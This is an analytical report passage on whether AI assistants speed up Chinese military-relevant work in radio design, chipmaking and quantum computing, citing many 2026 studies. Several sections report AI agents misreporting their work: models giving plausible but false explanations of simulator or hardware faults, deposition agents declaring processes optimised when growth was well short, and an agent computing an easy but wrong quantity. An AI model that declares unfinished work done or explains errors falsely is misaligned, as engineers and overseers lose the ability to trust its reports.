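China's military was looking for AI of this sort long before these cases, and does not depend on one researcher's Claude account to get it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to examine its ambitions for AI in command, surveillance and targeting.

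China also has capable models of its own. *RF-Agent* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions drawn from seven textbooks on radio-frequency (RF) engineering, the field behind radar and wireless equipment. On 1,000 questions, the American model GPT-4o scored 89.6%, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, scored 89.1% and 87.9%. When the models could look up passages in textbooks and papers, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.7% and GPT-4o 93.0%. The test is too easy to separate the best models, and GPT-4o was already old by 2026. But the results suggest that an adversary no longer needs an American model to get textbook knowledge of radio engineering.

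Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* raises the question of why these users chose Claude when China claims to have models that compete with American ones. The electronic-warfare researcher had another model running on an internal network but still used Claude to build the software. Convenience may be part of the reason, but it seems more likely that Claude was noticeably better at long programming jobs. Another China-linked operation found Claude's abilities attractive enough to try to copy them through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

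AI help may matter because it saves skilled labour. Militaries describe an attack as a "kill chain" that runs from finding a target to checking whether the strike worked. Anthropic notes in the introduction to its drone tests that improving any step has usually required experienced analysts or highly trained engineers. Even a rich country has a limited number of them. If AI let 1,000 engineers do their usual work in four-fifths of the time, to use invented figures, they could do as much as 1,250 could before. Training another 250 specialists would take years.

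China would probably have done this work without Claude, but it might have taken longer and left the same people less time for other projects. The time saved matters most for the electronic-warfare software, because a planning tool needs no factory and its users can adopt it as soon as they trust it. It matters less for torpedo defence, where the slow work comes later. There is no evidence that the PLA has adopted either result, so Anthropic's findings don't support the claim that Claude has changed the military balance around Taiwan.

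### AI-designed antennas and radio circuits

Anthropic does not report that the Chinese users asked Claude to design radar hardware, but engineers elsewhere have tried something close to it. In several recent projects, Claude controlled professional design software, ran simulations, studied the results and revised its work. In *Antenna Design at a Turning Point*, Mair and Baumgarten (2026) had it design Wi-Fi antennas for smart glasses. In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) asked for a satellite-navigation antenna with its amplifier on a single circuit board. Liang and Nagulu (2026) took on the hardest task in *TACS-RF*, using Claude to design most of a very high-frequency transmitter for purposes such as precision radar and gas analysis.

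An older approach uses a search program instead of a language model. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes such a program from the University of Southern California. It divides the metal layers of a radio chip into tiny squares, adds or removes metal at random, simulates the result and keeps the changes that help.

| Design | Designer | Design time | Performance | Built? |
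|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi antenna for smart glasses | Claude | About 2.5 hours | Mean efficiency of about 85% and 77% in its two frequency bands, simulated | No prototype reported |
| Satellite-navigation antenna and amplifier | Claude Fable 5 | About 2 hours | Met every requirement in simulation | Not yet |
| Transmitter at 240–251 GHz | Claude Opus 4.8, with human help | Under a week, against 2–3 months by hand | About 3 to 4 milliwatts, simulated | No |
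| Power amplifiers for car radar and wireless frequencies | Search program | Days to two weeks, against 6–12 months by hand | Over 30% efficient | Yes |

Claude's designs were competitive in simulation, where the transmitter's power was close to that of the better of two published designs Claude had received as references. But all of Claude's results in the table are simulated, and engineers in this field know how misleading simulation can be. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which presents another AI design method, warns that success in simulation is not enough to validate a design for manufacturing. It also lists dual-use applications among the method's risks.

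The projects show how such errors arise. In one of Mair and Baumgarten's earlier runs, faults in the simulator produced misleading results, and Claude offered a plausible explanation for them. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they used a different simulator. Heinrichs and colleagues inspected the circuit board and found that parts of its layout did not match what Claude had simulated. Claude corrected the mismatches after an engineer pointed them out.

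Claude also caught some problems unaided. While working on the navigation antenna, it found from a data sheet that its chosen operating point exceeded a transistor's voltage limit, and it redesigned the circuit. When another measure of the antenna's quality seemed stuck at the specification's limit, Claude traced the cause to its own habit of adjusting one dimension at a time, the sort of diagnosis a team would otherwise want from an experienced colleague. It then varied two dimensions together and got a better result.

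The saving in labour may be greater than the table shows, because radio design normally needs several kinds of specialist. Princeton University (2025) reports that each stage of designing a wireless chip takes intense work by experts from many fields, which causes long delays and high costs. Claude designed the navigation antenna, its circuit and the board layout, and chose parts that suppliers had in stock. The engineer wrote the requirements, settled trade-offs and reviewed the results, but did not operate the design software.

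That arrangement suits the Chinese institutions better than it would suit an armed group, because someone still has to write a precise specification and notice when an answer is wrong. In Liang and Nagulu's work, the human designer also supplied transistor layouts and was to assemble the final chip. One of the Wi-Fi antennas improved after an outside expert suggested where the remaining losses might come from and Claude tested the idea. People who already know the field can therefore get the most from the model, contrary to the worry that AI mainly helps beginners.

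A complete military radar would take much more work than any of these. Its transmitter may need many kilowatts, while the one Claude designed produces a few thousandths of a watt. Mair and Baumgarten suggest that several agents could share the design of an array of antenna elements with its filters and wiring, but they have not tried it. AI help with signal processing also has limits. In *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (2026), a small Qwen 3.5 model chose between ways to process radar signals, but its instructions had to include all the radar knowledge it needed to choose correctly.

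Heinrichs and colleagues think that OpenAI's GPT Sol or Kimi K3 should be able to do what Claude did for them, but they did not test either. If they are right about Kimi K3, an adversary could run a similar design process on its own computers. In their experience, only models released since early to mid-2026 can reliably operate engineering software for hours at a time, so this ability may still be spreading.

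The strongest results from real hardware come from specialised AI rather than general-purpose models. According to Electronics For You, Princeton researchers trained such AI to lay out radio chips, and the manufactured circuits matched or sometimes outperformed those of experienced engineers. *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* (Zhou, Karahan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates amplifiers from this line of work at frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz. A state laboratory with good simulators and enough computing power could develop similar methods without using Claude.

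These programs also weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge. Hossein Hashemi, who supervised the Southern California work and has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, told Gruet that he could not explain why the program's designs were better than his own. The search program found them without learning his skill or anyone else's. The team still needed a factory to make the chips, and used Tower Semiconductor's standard manufacturing process in Newport Beach, California.

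## Making advanced semiconductors

The Southern California team could send its radio-chip layouts to an existing factory, but a country that wants to make its own advanced chips has to build the factory, which is much harder. Chips are made on a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon. Machines coat the wafer with a film (deposition), project a pattern onto it with light (lithography), cut the pattern into the film (etching) and then start on the next layer. According to Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, a chip takes hundreds of specialised steps, nearly half of which use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch or deposit material.

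### Where the knowledge is scarce

Textbooks explain the physics of each step, but a newcomer also has to make hundreds of steps work together. The usual measure of success is yield, the share of finished chips that work. If every step were equally reliable and failed independently of the others, then:

yield = (share of chips that survive one step)^(number of steps)

If a process has 500 steps and 99.9% of chips survive each one, the yield is 61%, meaning that 61% of the chips work. At 99.99% the yield rises to 95%, and at 99% it falls below 1%. Real steps are neither equally reliable nor independent, but the calculation shows how a rival could perform almost every step well and still produce very few working chips. Faults are also hard to trace. Yanguas-Gil (2026) warns in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* that contamination or low yield can go undetected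 through several later steps. Factories therefore raise their yield over long production runs by finding defects and working back to the causes.

Each step has a recipe, which is a combination of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature. Kanarik and her colleagues, who all worked for the American toolmaker Lam Research, say a single test costs more than $1,000. Engineers typically try about 100 combinations out of what may be many trillions. A recipe may also need retuning when it moves to another machine.

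Lithography uses a different kind of recipe, which adjusts the pattern to compensate for the way light distorts small shapes. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the basic settings may need only a few dozen lines, while the rules for particular patterns can run to tens of thousands. A rule that fixes one spot can cause errors in another. The reasons for past changes are scattered across engineers, code and logs, so even engineers at the factory that owns a recipe may struggle to explain it.

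A wafer takes many weeks to go through an advanced process, which limits how much time fast advice can save. Suppose engineers spend two weeks planning a change and wait ten weeks for finished wafers. Advice that makes the planning ten times faster cuts the design cycle from 12 weeks to 10.2, a saving of 15%. Advice good enough to spare the factory one full cycle saves 12 weeks, about as much as the faster planning saves over nearly seven cycles.

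Engineers can avoid some of this waiting by testing one step on its own. If planning and testing each take a day, the fast adviser cuts the cycle from two days to 1.1. AI should therefore speed up the tuning of individual steps much more than the later work of getting them all to work on the same wafer.

### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. This light can print finer patterns than the 193-nanometre light in the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which cost about $250 million each. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep them out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. China has tried to hire people with some of the knowledge it lacks.

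Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The account relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters' questions.

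The two people said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the veterans' intimate knowledge of the technology. China seems to have valued that knowledge highly. Its recruitment drive for chip experts abroad, launched in 2019, offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), several times what it had paid Gowadia for his work on the cruise missile. The recruits included Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

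But the prototype also needed a great deal that the veterans could not carry in their heads:

- The project salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer.
- It used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.
- A research institute in Changchun worked out how to feed the EUV light into the optical system.
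- About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together, with bonuses for those who succeeded.

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, helped to coordinate thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country.

The prototype's main weakness was its optics. ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for its optical systems, whose mirrors take months to make. A former ASML engineer may know what a mirror has to do without knowing how Zeiss makes it, so hiring from ASML brought in only part of the necessary knowledge. The team also failed to match the size of ASML's machines, which are about as big as a school bus. It made the prototype many times larger to get more power, and the machine fills nearly an entire factory floor.

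Reuters describes the prototype as the culmination of a six-year government effort. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and took until 2019 to reach commercial chips. China may move faster because, as the former ASML engineer Jeff Koch told Reuters, it already knows that commercial EUV is possible. Klaus Fuchs's description gave the Soviet bomb team a similar advantage.

### Chinese lithography in late 2026

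The prototype had still not produced a chip by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October a separate Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, compared with 250 watts or more in ASML's production machines. The company said that 90% of the components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names output power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

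| Who | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex, according to Tom's Hardware | A commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| The bank UBS, in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) | Chinese EUV machines | Unlikely before the late 2030s |

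These forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. A prototype could print a few working chips in 2030 and still be years from running continuously in a factory. UBS thinks China's abilities resemble those of ASML around 2004, about 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV systems. UBS bases this partly on a surge in Chinese patents, which is rather weak evidence because a patent doesn't show that a machine works reliably.

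Announcements of progress also serve political purposes. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two South Korean professors on the motives. Ahn Jin-ho thinks China may want to persuade the United States that its restrictions are futile, and Kim Hyung-joon says that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results. Ahn says China announced a DUV machine some years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

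In July, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group was leading mass production of Chinese immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents this as an embarrassment for the forecasters. But the forecast could still be right, because China planned to build only about five of the machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while James puts ASML's output at 130 a year.

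Chinese companies do better in etching and deposition. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, once bought roughly half of its factory equipment from American suppliers, and TrendForce reports that it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. China is therefore overcoming part of its machine shortage through years of heavy spending, and none of these reports credits an AI adviser.

### Engineers against algorithms

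Kanarik and her colleagues tested how to find a good recipe at the lowest cost. They built a game in which players chose settings for a simulated etching machine to cut a deep, narrow hole to a tight specification. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, based on real laboratory costs. A randomly chosen recipe had about one chance in 33,000 of meeting the target.

Six process engineers with doctorates played. The three senior engineers spent about half as much as the three juniors for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. The researchers then tried three programs that used Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model from past results and uses it to choose the next test. The programs began with no knowledge of etching, and only 13 of their 300 attempts reached the target for less than the best engineer had. When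 the researchers let one of the failed attempts continue, it reached the target for $739,000.

The cheapest method was to have the engineer start the work and a program finish it. The engineer gave the program the early results and the range of settings he or she judged worth searching. With the best program and handover point, the median cost was $52,000. Handing over earlier gave the program too little guidance, while handing over later wasted money because the engineer was slow at the final adjustments, when all the measurements had to meet their targets at once.

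Much of the engineer's contribution was to narrow the range of settings to search. A random recipe from the engineer's range was about 90 times more likely to succeed than one from the full range. A range of settings is easy to write down, so this part of an expert's skill isn't very tacit. An AI model that had learned the general behaviour of plasmas might be able to supply it.

The experiment covered one simulated step. The researchers avoided real wafers partly because variation between wafers, instruments and machines would have made the results hard to interpret. That variation is a large part of what a factory's engineers have to learn, so the experiment probably makes process development look easier than it is.

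### Language models as process engineers

Unlike the 2023 programs, which started with no information about etching, today's language models have trained on textbooks and research papers. Researchers have begun to use them for the early work that Kanarik's engineers did. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) uses a language model to suggest how to adjust an etching simulator to match a handful of real measurements, at a stage when a statistical model has too little data to be reliable. People still supplied some of the expertise by including simple rules in the model's instructions for interpreting errors in the depth and angle of the etched shape.

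Models can also tune a process without such rules, though not always well. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both old by late-2026 standards. Each agent controlled a simulation of atomic layer deposition, which grows a very thin film by exposing a surface to two chemicals in turn. The film grows too slowly if the exposures are too short, while overly long exposures waste time and material. The agents received no information about the particular process and had to find the shortest exposures that still gave nearly full growth.

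The agents reported success in every run but one, typically after 5 to 26 experiments. But when they started the slowest process with exposures that were far too short, they declared it optimised with average growth at 92% of the full rate for o3 and 86% for GPT-5. Repeated runs from the same starting point also ended with noticeably different settings. In a factory, a wrong setting that an agent has marked as finished could be worse than an unfinished one, because engineers may not think to check it when chips fail.

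The other Yanguas-Gil paper, a review, describes a test in which agents had to choose the right chemicals and commands to grow a given material. GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 out of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.93, and o3 0.96. Models tended to do worse on processes that seldom appear in the published literature and on those with counter-intuitive chemistry. This makes it less likely that a public model could reproduce a leading factory's methods, because factories publish few of their recipes.

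The most striking result for China comes from Li, Dong and colleagues in Shanghai, who built an agent that revises lithography recipes and gave it ten trials on each of 20 small layouts. The agent cut the average worst printing error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on one layer of the chip and from 22.1 to 15.7 on another. Bayesian optimisation reduced the errors only to 17.9 and 21.8, though the comparison is a little unfair because it could adjust existing settings but not write new rules. A more ordinary agent, which could make the same kinds of edits and had the same number of trials, reached 16.5 and 17.8.

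Good record-keeping explains part of the difference. After every trial, the agent wrote down what it had changed, what had happened and when the lesson might not apply. Without these notes and the history of earlier trials, its error on the first layer was 8.1 nanometres instead of 5.4. Such records can preserve knowledge that would otherwise stay scattered among engineers and logs.

The agent ran on the researchers' own computers, using Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model from China. The researchers did not need an American model, but they needed licensed software from the German company Siemens to test each recipe. The results are simulated, and the layouts come from an academic design library for 45-nanometre technology, many generations behind the most advanced chips.

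### Finding out why chips fail

Fault diagnosis may be a better use for an AI adviser than choosing recipes, since factories already collect more information than engineers have time to read. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an agent that answers failure analysts' questions by working out which sources it needs, searching them and writing up the result. Its developers report that it worked reliably without supervision in a production environment.

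*SemiFA* (2026) also ranks possible causes. It combines pictures of the defect with the machine's recent alarms, its temperature, pressure and gas-flow readings, and the five most similar past defects. It can, for example, connect a ring-shaped flaw with a drift in an etching machine's power supply.

Both systems depend on a factory's own records. A new factory has few past defects on record, so the same software would be much less useful there than at a company that has made chips for decades. AI diagnosis could therefore widen the gap between the leading chipmakers and their rivals, at least until the rivals have made enough chips to build up their own records.

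### Agents that design chips

AI has advanced faster in chip design, where most of the work is done on a computer and a simulation can check each change quickly. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. The agent produced a layout ready to send to a factory in 12 hours, without human help. The processor would be about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011.

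*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the first version needed a very precise specification and had a limited understanding of timing, meaning whether signals arrive when the circuit needs them. Some people in the industry also suspected that the task was easier than it looked, because the models might have trained on openly available processors of the same type. The second version designed an accelerator, a chip for running AI models, in 80 hours.

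By November 2026, *ChipOmni* (2026) had turned a plain-language description of a small single-chip computer into a layout that passed the final checks before manufacture, with no human intervention after the start. The chip has a processor, memory and several connections to other devices. Its layout contains 224,181 basic circuit blocks, which is a large step in eight months but still tiny compared with a leading AI chip, which has more than 100 billion transistors.

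Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, usually depend more on a designer's experience. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), agents also took these circuits through to layout, while a person set the policy and the specification. A supervising agent independently checked every result, so the project did not have to rely on the design agents' own reports. This is a sensible precaution because agents can declare success too early, as the deposition agents did.

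A US rule of November 2026 covers chip design together with remote computing, but China has more trouble producing advanced chips than designing them. Huawei already designs such chips, and Reuters' sources said that export restrictions had held back its production of them. Faster design would let Chinese companies try more ideas and might help them get more out of older manufacturing technology. It could matter more to a smaller country with few chip designers, if a foreign factory agreed to make its chips.

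### How much of a hired engineer AI could replace

The strongest reason to worry about AI advice in chipmaking is that it could help engineers tune individual steps. Kanarik's senior engineers needed about half as much money as the juniors. If an AI adviser could raise a junior team to the senior level, a country with many young engineers and few veterans might save a lot of money over hundreds of steps. Huawei keeps the teams in its part of the effort apart to protect secrecy, so an experienced engineer on one team can't easily help another. A model running on the project's own computers could advise every team at once. It could also reduce the need to recruit experienced engineers with signing bonuses and give them false identity cards.

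However, some of what the veterans contributed may be harder to replace. ASML says it restricts EUV knowledge to selected employees even inside the company, so a public model has probably never been trained on the most useful parts. It could still learn a good deal from patents, papers and textbooks, and might suggest sensible explanations for a fault, but it would lack the experience of someone who had seen the same fault on the same kind of machine.

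The Shenzhen project also shows that excellent advice can leave major problems unsolved. It had some of the best human advisers available, thousands of engineers and strong political support, yet its prototype had produced no chips more than a year after completion. An AI model with real expertise in optics might have made up for the team's lack of advisers from Zeiss, and might well shorten the search for a way to make the mirrors. The project would still need the polishing and measuring equipment, and months to make each mirror and find out whether the advice was right.

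Scarce data may become less of an obstacle. Each Chinese DUV machine that enters a factory will produce records of what went wrong and what fixed it. In the Shenzhen laboratory, a camera films each graduate's desk to document how they take components apart and reassemble them. If the project keeps those recordings, it could use them to train or instruct an AI adviser in skills that ASML's engineers never wrote down.

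## Building and running quantum computers

Physicists in Beijing have already turned their engineers' unwritten skills into instructions for an AI agent that runs a quantum computer. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit is always one or the other. An exact description of *n* linked qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about a thousand for ten qubits and a billion for thirty. Reading the qubits gives only one ordinary string of bits, so the machine is faster only at problems for which somebody has found a way to make the wrong answers cancel out.

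One such problem is finding the prime factors of a very large number. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only because this is so hard to do on ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method that would do it quickly, and a version of it also breaks elliptic-curve encryption. A state with a large and reliable enough quantum computer could read much of what these systems protect, including messages it had recorded years before. This is the main reason governments treat quantum computers, which might also help chemists and drug companies, as dual-use. Newer encryption that resists quantum attack will reduce the danger, but it can't protect messages already recorded.

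### The work on a screen and the work in a clean room

A team first has to make the qubits. Superconducting qubits are tiny circuits on a chip, made in a clean room with some of the same methods as ordinary chips. Other machines use single atoms held in place by laser beams. The team then needs equipment to control the qubits. A superconducting chip works at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, inside a special refrigerator, while electronics outside send it precisely timed microwave pulses.

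Calibration means finding the right frequency, strength and length of pulse for each qubit. The right settings drift, so the team has to keep repeating the work. Even a well-calibrated qubit makes far too many errors for code-breaking, and error correction deals with this by spreading one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. In the surface code, a common scheme, the relationship is roughly:

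logical error rate ∝ (*p*/*p*₀)^((*d*+1)/2), using about 2*d*² physical qubits

Here *p* is the error rate of the physical qubits, *p*₀ is a threshold and *d* is the size of the code. If *p* is above the threshold, adding qubits makes errors more likely. If *p* is half the threshold, bringing the right-hand side down to one in a million takes about 3,000 physical qubits for each logical one. If *p* is a quarter of the threshold, it takes about 700. Better calibration can therefore greatly reduce the hardware needed, provided it lowers the error rate and doesn't only save time.

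Once a superconducting chip is cold, people control and measure it entirely through electronic signals, usually with Python programs. *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the field suits language models. Calibration, error correction and much of device design can be done on a computer, but making the chip and wiring the refrigerator require hands-on work.

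### The first agents on quantum processors

In *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) connected a group of language-model agents to a 16-qubit superconducting processor and let them use three neighbouring qubits. The researchers deliberately gave one qubit the wrong settings, and the agents corrected them by following a written procedure. When one measurement was too short to give a clear answer, the agents repeated it for longer.

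A harder task was to find settings that would make two qubits interact. The agents found a working set in three hours, using less than $5 worth of model time. Cao and colleagues had given them their own rules of thumb for where to search next. The agents then linked three qubits in a shared quantum state, at a level the researchers describe as equal to what human scientists achieve. The agents wrote code faster than people but took longer to inspect the results, so the researchers judged overall efficiency "comparable".

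At the University of Chicago, Li and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce a published experiment on how reading a qubit can disturb it. A chatbot extracted the method from the journal article, and the system adapted it to the laboratory's instruments, wrote the code and ran the measurement. This took about three minutes once the prompts were prepared. The researchers did not time a person doing the same job, and they consider the system's heavy dependence on their own laboratory's documents a significant limitation.

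American laboratories have since moved to stronger models. *GPT-5.6 Sol Automates Qubit Calibration at MIT* (Cross, 2026) reports that an MIT group used the OpenAI model to calibrate qubits, saving months of manual work.

### A 112-qubit processor in Beijing

In *Vibe Calibration*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) describe how an AI agent calibrated a 112-qubit processor at the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. They began with a one-qubit device, where an expert checked every step, and moved on to 16 qubits, where the agent called for help only with unfamiliar faults. A language model wrote up the methods that had worked as "Skills", decision trees containing measurement commands, tests for accepting a result and instructions for going back when a test fails. Before the 112-qubit calibration, the team also trained one of China's open-weight Qwen models on 120 steps that human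 operators had approved.

| | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time for all 112 qubits | 18–24 hours (estimate) | 4.7 hours |
| Time for a sample of 16 qubits | 3.8 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Qubits with a valid energy-lifetime measurement | 112 | 108 |
| Median energy lifetime | 95.7 microseconds | 96.2 microseconds |
| Median time before noise scrambles the qubit's state | 14.4 microseconds | 7.9 microseconds |

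The 16-qubit comparison is more convincing because Xu and colleagues timed both sides, though they used only one expert. The two sets of results agreed on 14 of the 16 qubits.

The agent did worse than the expert in the last row of the table. The expert had tuned each qubit to the point where magnetic noise affects it least, while the agent only came close. Xu and colleagues attribute the worse result to the choice of operating point, not to a fault in the chip. But finding the best operating point is part of calibrating a qubit, so the agent may have saved some of the time on the full processor by working less carefully. In the smaller sample, the difference was not statistically significant.

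The agent calibrated many qubits at once, but only their individual settings. The team left operations between pairs of qubits, which every useful quantum program needs, for later work. People also had to reconnect cables by hand during the run, and the 4.7 hours include that time.

In a side project, the team turned a procedure from an engineer's notebook into another Skill. A non-expert then used it to check 14 signal lines serving 98 qubit positions, which normally takes an expert's sustained attention. A laboratory can therefore pass on part of an engineer's tacit knowledge, but only after someone who has that knowledge helps write it down.

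### Three months on an atom-based machine

In *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*, an overlapping group in Beijing (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on routine maintenance of a quantum processor that holds rubidium atoms in laser light. Over 90 days the agent carried out more than 850 tasks, including checking lasers, moving mirrors in small steps and tuning operations between two qubits. People set the goals and handled anything outside the written procedures. Ordinary software enforced the safety limits, so the model could not override them.

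Guo and colleagues made no controlled comparison with human operators, so their results don't show how much labour the agent saved. The results do show that such a system can be useful for months, not just in a single demonstration. The researchers also describe the agent's blind spots. On one occasion a laser seemed to have drifted badly, but somebody had just adjusted it by hand. The agent could not identify the cause from the instrument readings, and it had no record of what people in the room had done.

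The American company QuEra also uses an agent on its lasers. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* reports that the agent restores a laser to its correct frequency in seconds and has tuned lasers to five times lower noise. If lower laser noise means fewer qubit errors, the noise reduction would matter more for code-breaking than faster calibration would.

### Recognising a wrong result

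An agent can run an experiment without difficulty and still measure the wrong thing. In *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows*, Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to turn published research into experiments on two machines from the French company Pasqal, one in Canada and one in Saudi Arabia. Repeating a well-known 2019 experiment took three messages from a researcher, and the first jobs were running in under an hour. The agent also correctly determined that the machine could not produce the state the researchers had first requested.

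The next experiment had been described only in a theory paper, and the work on it took 43 exchanges. The agent had chosen to compute a quantity that was easy to calculate but could not identify the state the agent was looking for. The data looked plausible, and only a specialist could see the mistake. In another case, the agent gave a convincing but false explanation of a hardware problem.

Other agents have done better when designed to question their results. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026), agents checked one another's work on quantum spins in diamond. Their first experiment agreed with their theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal was drifting. The agents treated the result as inconclusive, changed the method and repeated the experiment.

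Examples of past calibrations also help models diagnose problems. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 243 samples of calibration plots. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 out of 100 for describing the plots but 52.7 for classifying the outcomes they showed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for diagnosing problems rose from 71.2 to 89.8 when it also received labelled examples of earlier plots. These models are several generations old, but an established laboratory's archive of earlier plots probably still gives its agents an advantage, much as a chip factory's defect records do.

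### Design, fabrication and error correction

AI has had narrower successes in designing the devices themselves. In *zenDot* (2026), a language model proposed changes to semiconductor qubits and a physics simulator tested them. In one task, six proposals raised the target measure by 36%. But the model could change only one variable in each study, which is far from designing a processor. *Physical Design Automation for Planar Superconducting Quantum Chips* (Feldmeier and Walter, 2026) reports that most teams still do most layout steps by hand. Feldmeier and Walter's software produces a complete layout automatically.

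Design gets harder when it depends on a particular piece of material. Some experimental devices use irregular crystal flakes, each of which needs its own layout. In *Domain advantage in two-dimensional quantum-device design with multi-modal agentic harness*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents with conventional tools could often draw the device when given the flake's outline, but struggled to find the outline in a microscope image.

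Gains in the clean room have come more from machines than from advice. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) describes a robotic arm that took over one chemical step in making superconducting devices. The variation in electrical resistance between chips fell from about 7% to 2%. As with PCR, equipment replaced a technician's skill, and a newcomer would have to buy or build that equipment.

Error correction has benefited from specialised AI. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), a Google team used the errors that its Willow processor detected to adjust the controls while the processor kept running. This made the logical qubit 3.5 times more stable when the researchers deliberately introduced drift. Long computations may need this method because they can't stop for recalibration, but the method requires a processor that can already run error correction.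 Researchers are also using AI to look for better error-correcting codes (*OmniQEC*, 2026) and fault-tolerant circuits (*Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, 2026). A better error-correcting code could reduce the number of physical qubits a machine needs to break encryption, and every programme can use the code once somebody publishes it.

### Export controls on quantum technology

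The United States introduced broad export controls on quantum technology on 6 September 2024. According to *Department of Commerce Releases Export Controls on Quantum Technologies* (2024), they cover quantum computers, related equipment, components and materials, and the software and technology for developing and maintaining them. The new licence requirements apply worldwide and followed extensive discussions with international partners, according to the Federal Register (2024). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies* (2024) adds that countries with equivalent controls qualify for a licence exception.

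Quantum laboratories in the United States employ many foreign researchers, and showing them controlled know-how can count as a deemed export. The rule included exclusions for deemed exports, but JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing* (2024) notes that it also created reporting duties that cover them. BIS asked for comments on this part of the policy before finalizing it. The compromise lets laboratories keep their foreign staff while the government learns who is receiving the technology.

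Europe is still debating its own controls. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, reports that the industry group QuIC wants faster licences under the EU's controls, though it has no data on how long they take now. In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules on advanced chips and remote computing. The summary of the new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not mention quantum items.

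The 2024 controls are better suited to restricting equipment, such as refrigerators, than AI assistants. Specific advice from a model could count as controlled technology, but much of the software for these agents is public, which generally puts it outside the EAR. Li and colleagues put theirs on GitHub. NVIDIA released an open-weight model for reading calibration plots, based on a Chinese Qwen model. NVIDIA's model scored 74.7 in *QCalEval* without examples, ahead of every general-purpose model tested.

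### What China and a newcomer would gain

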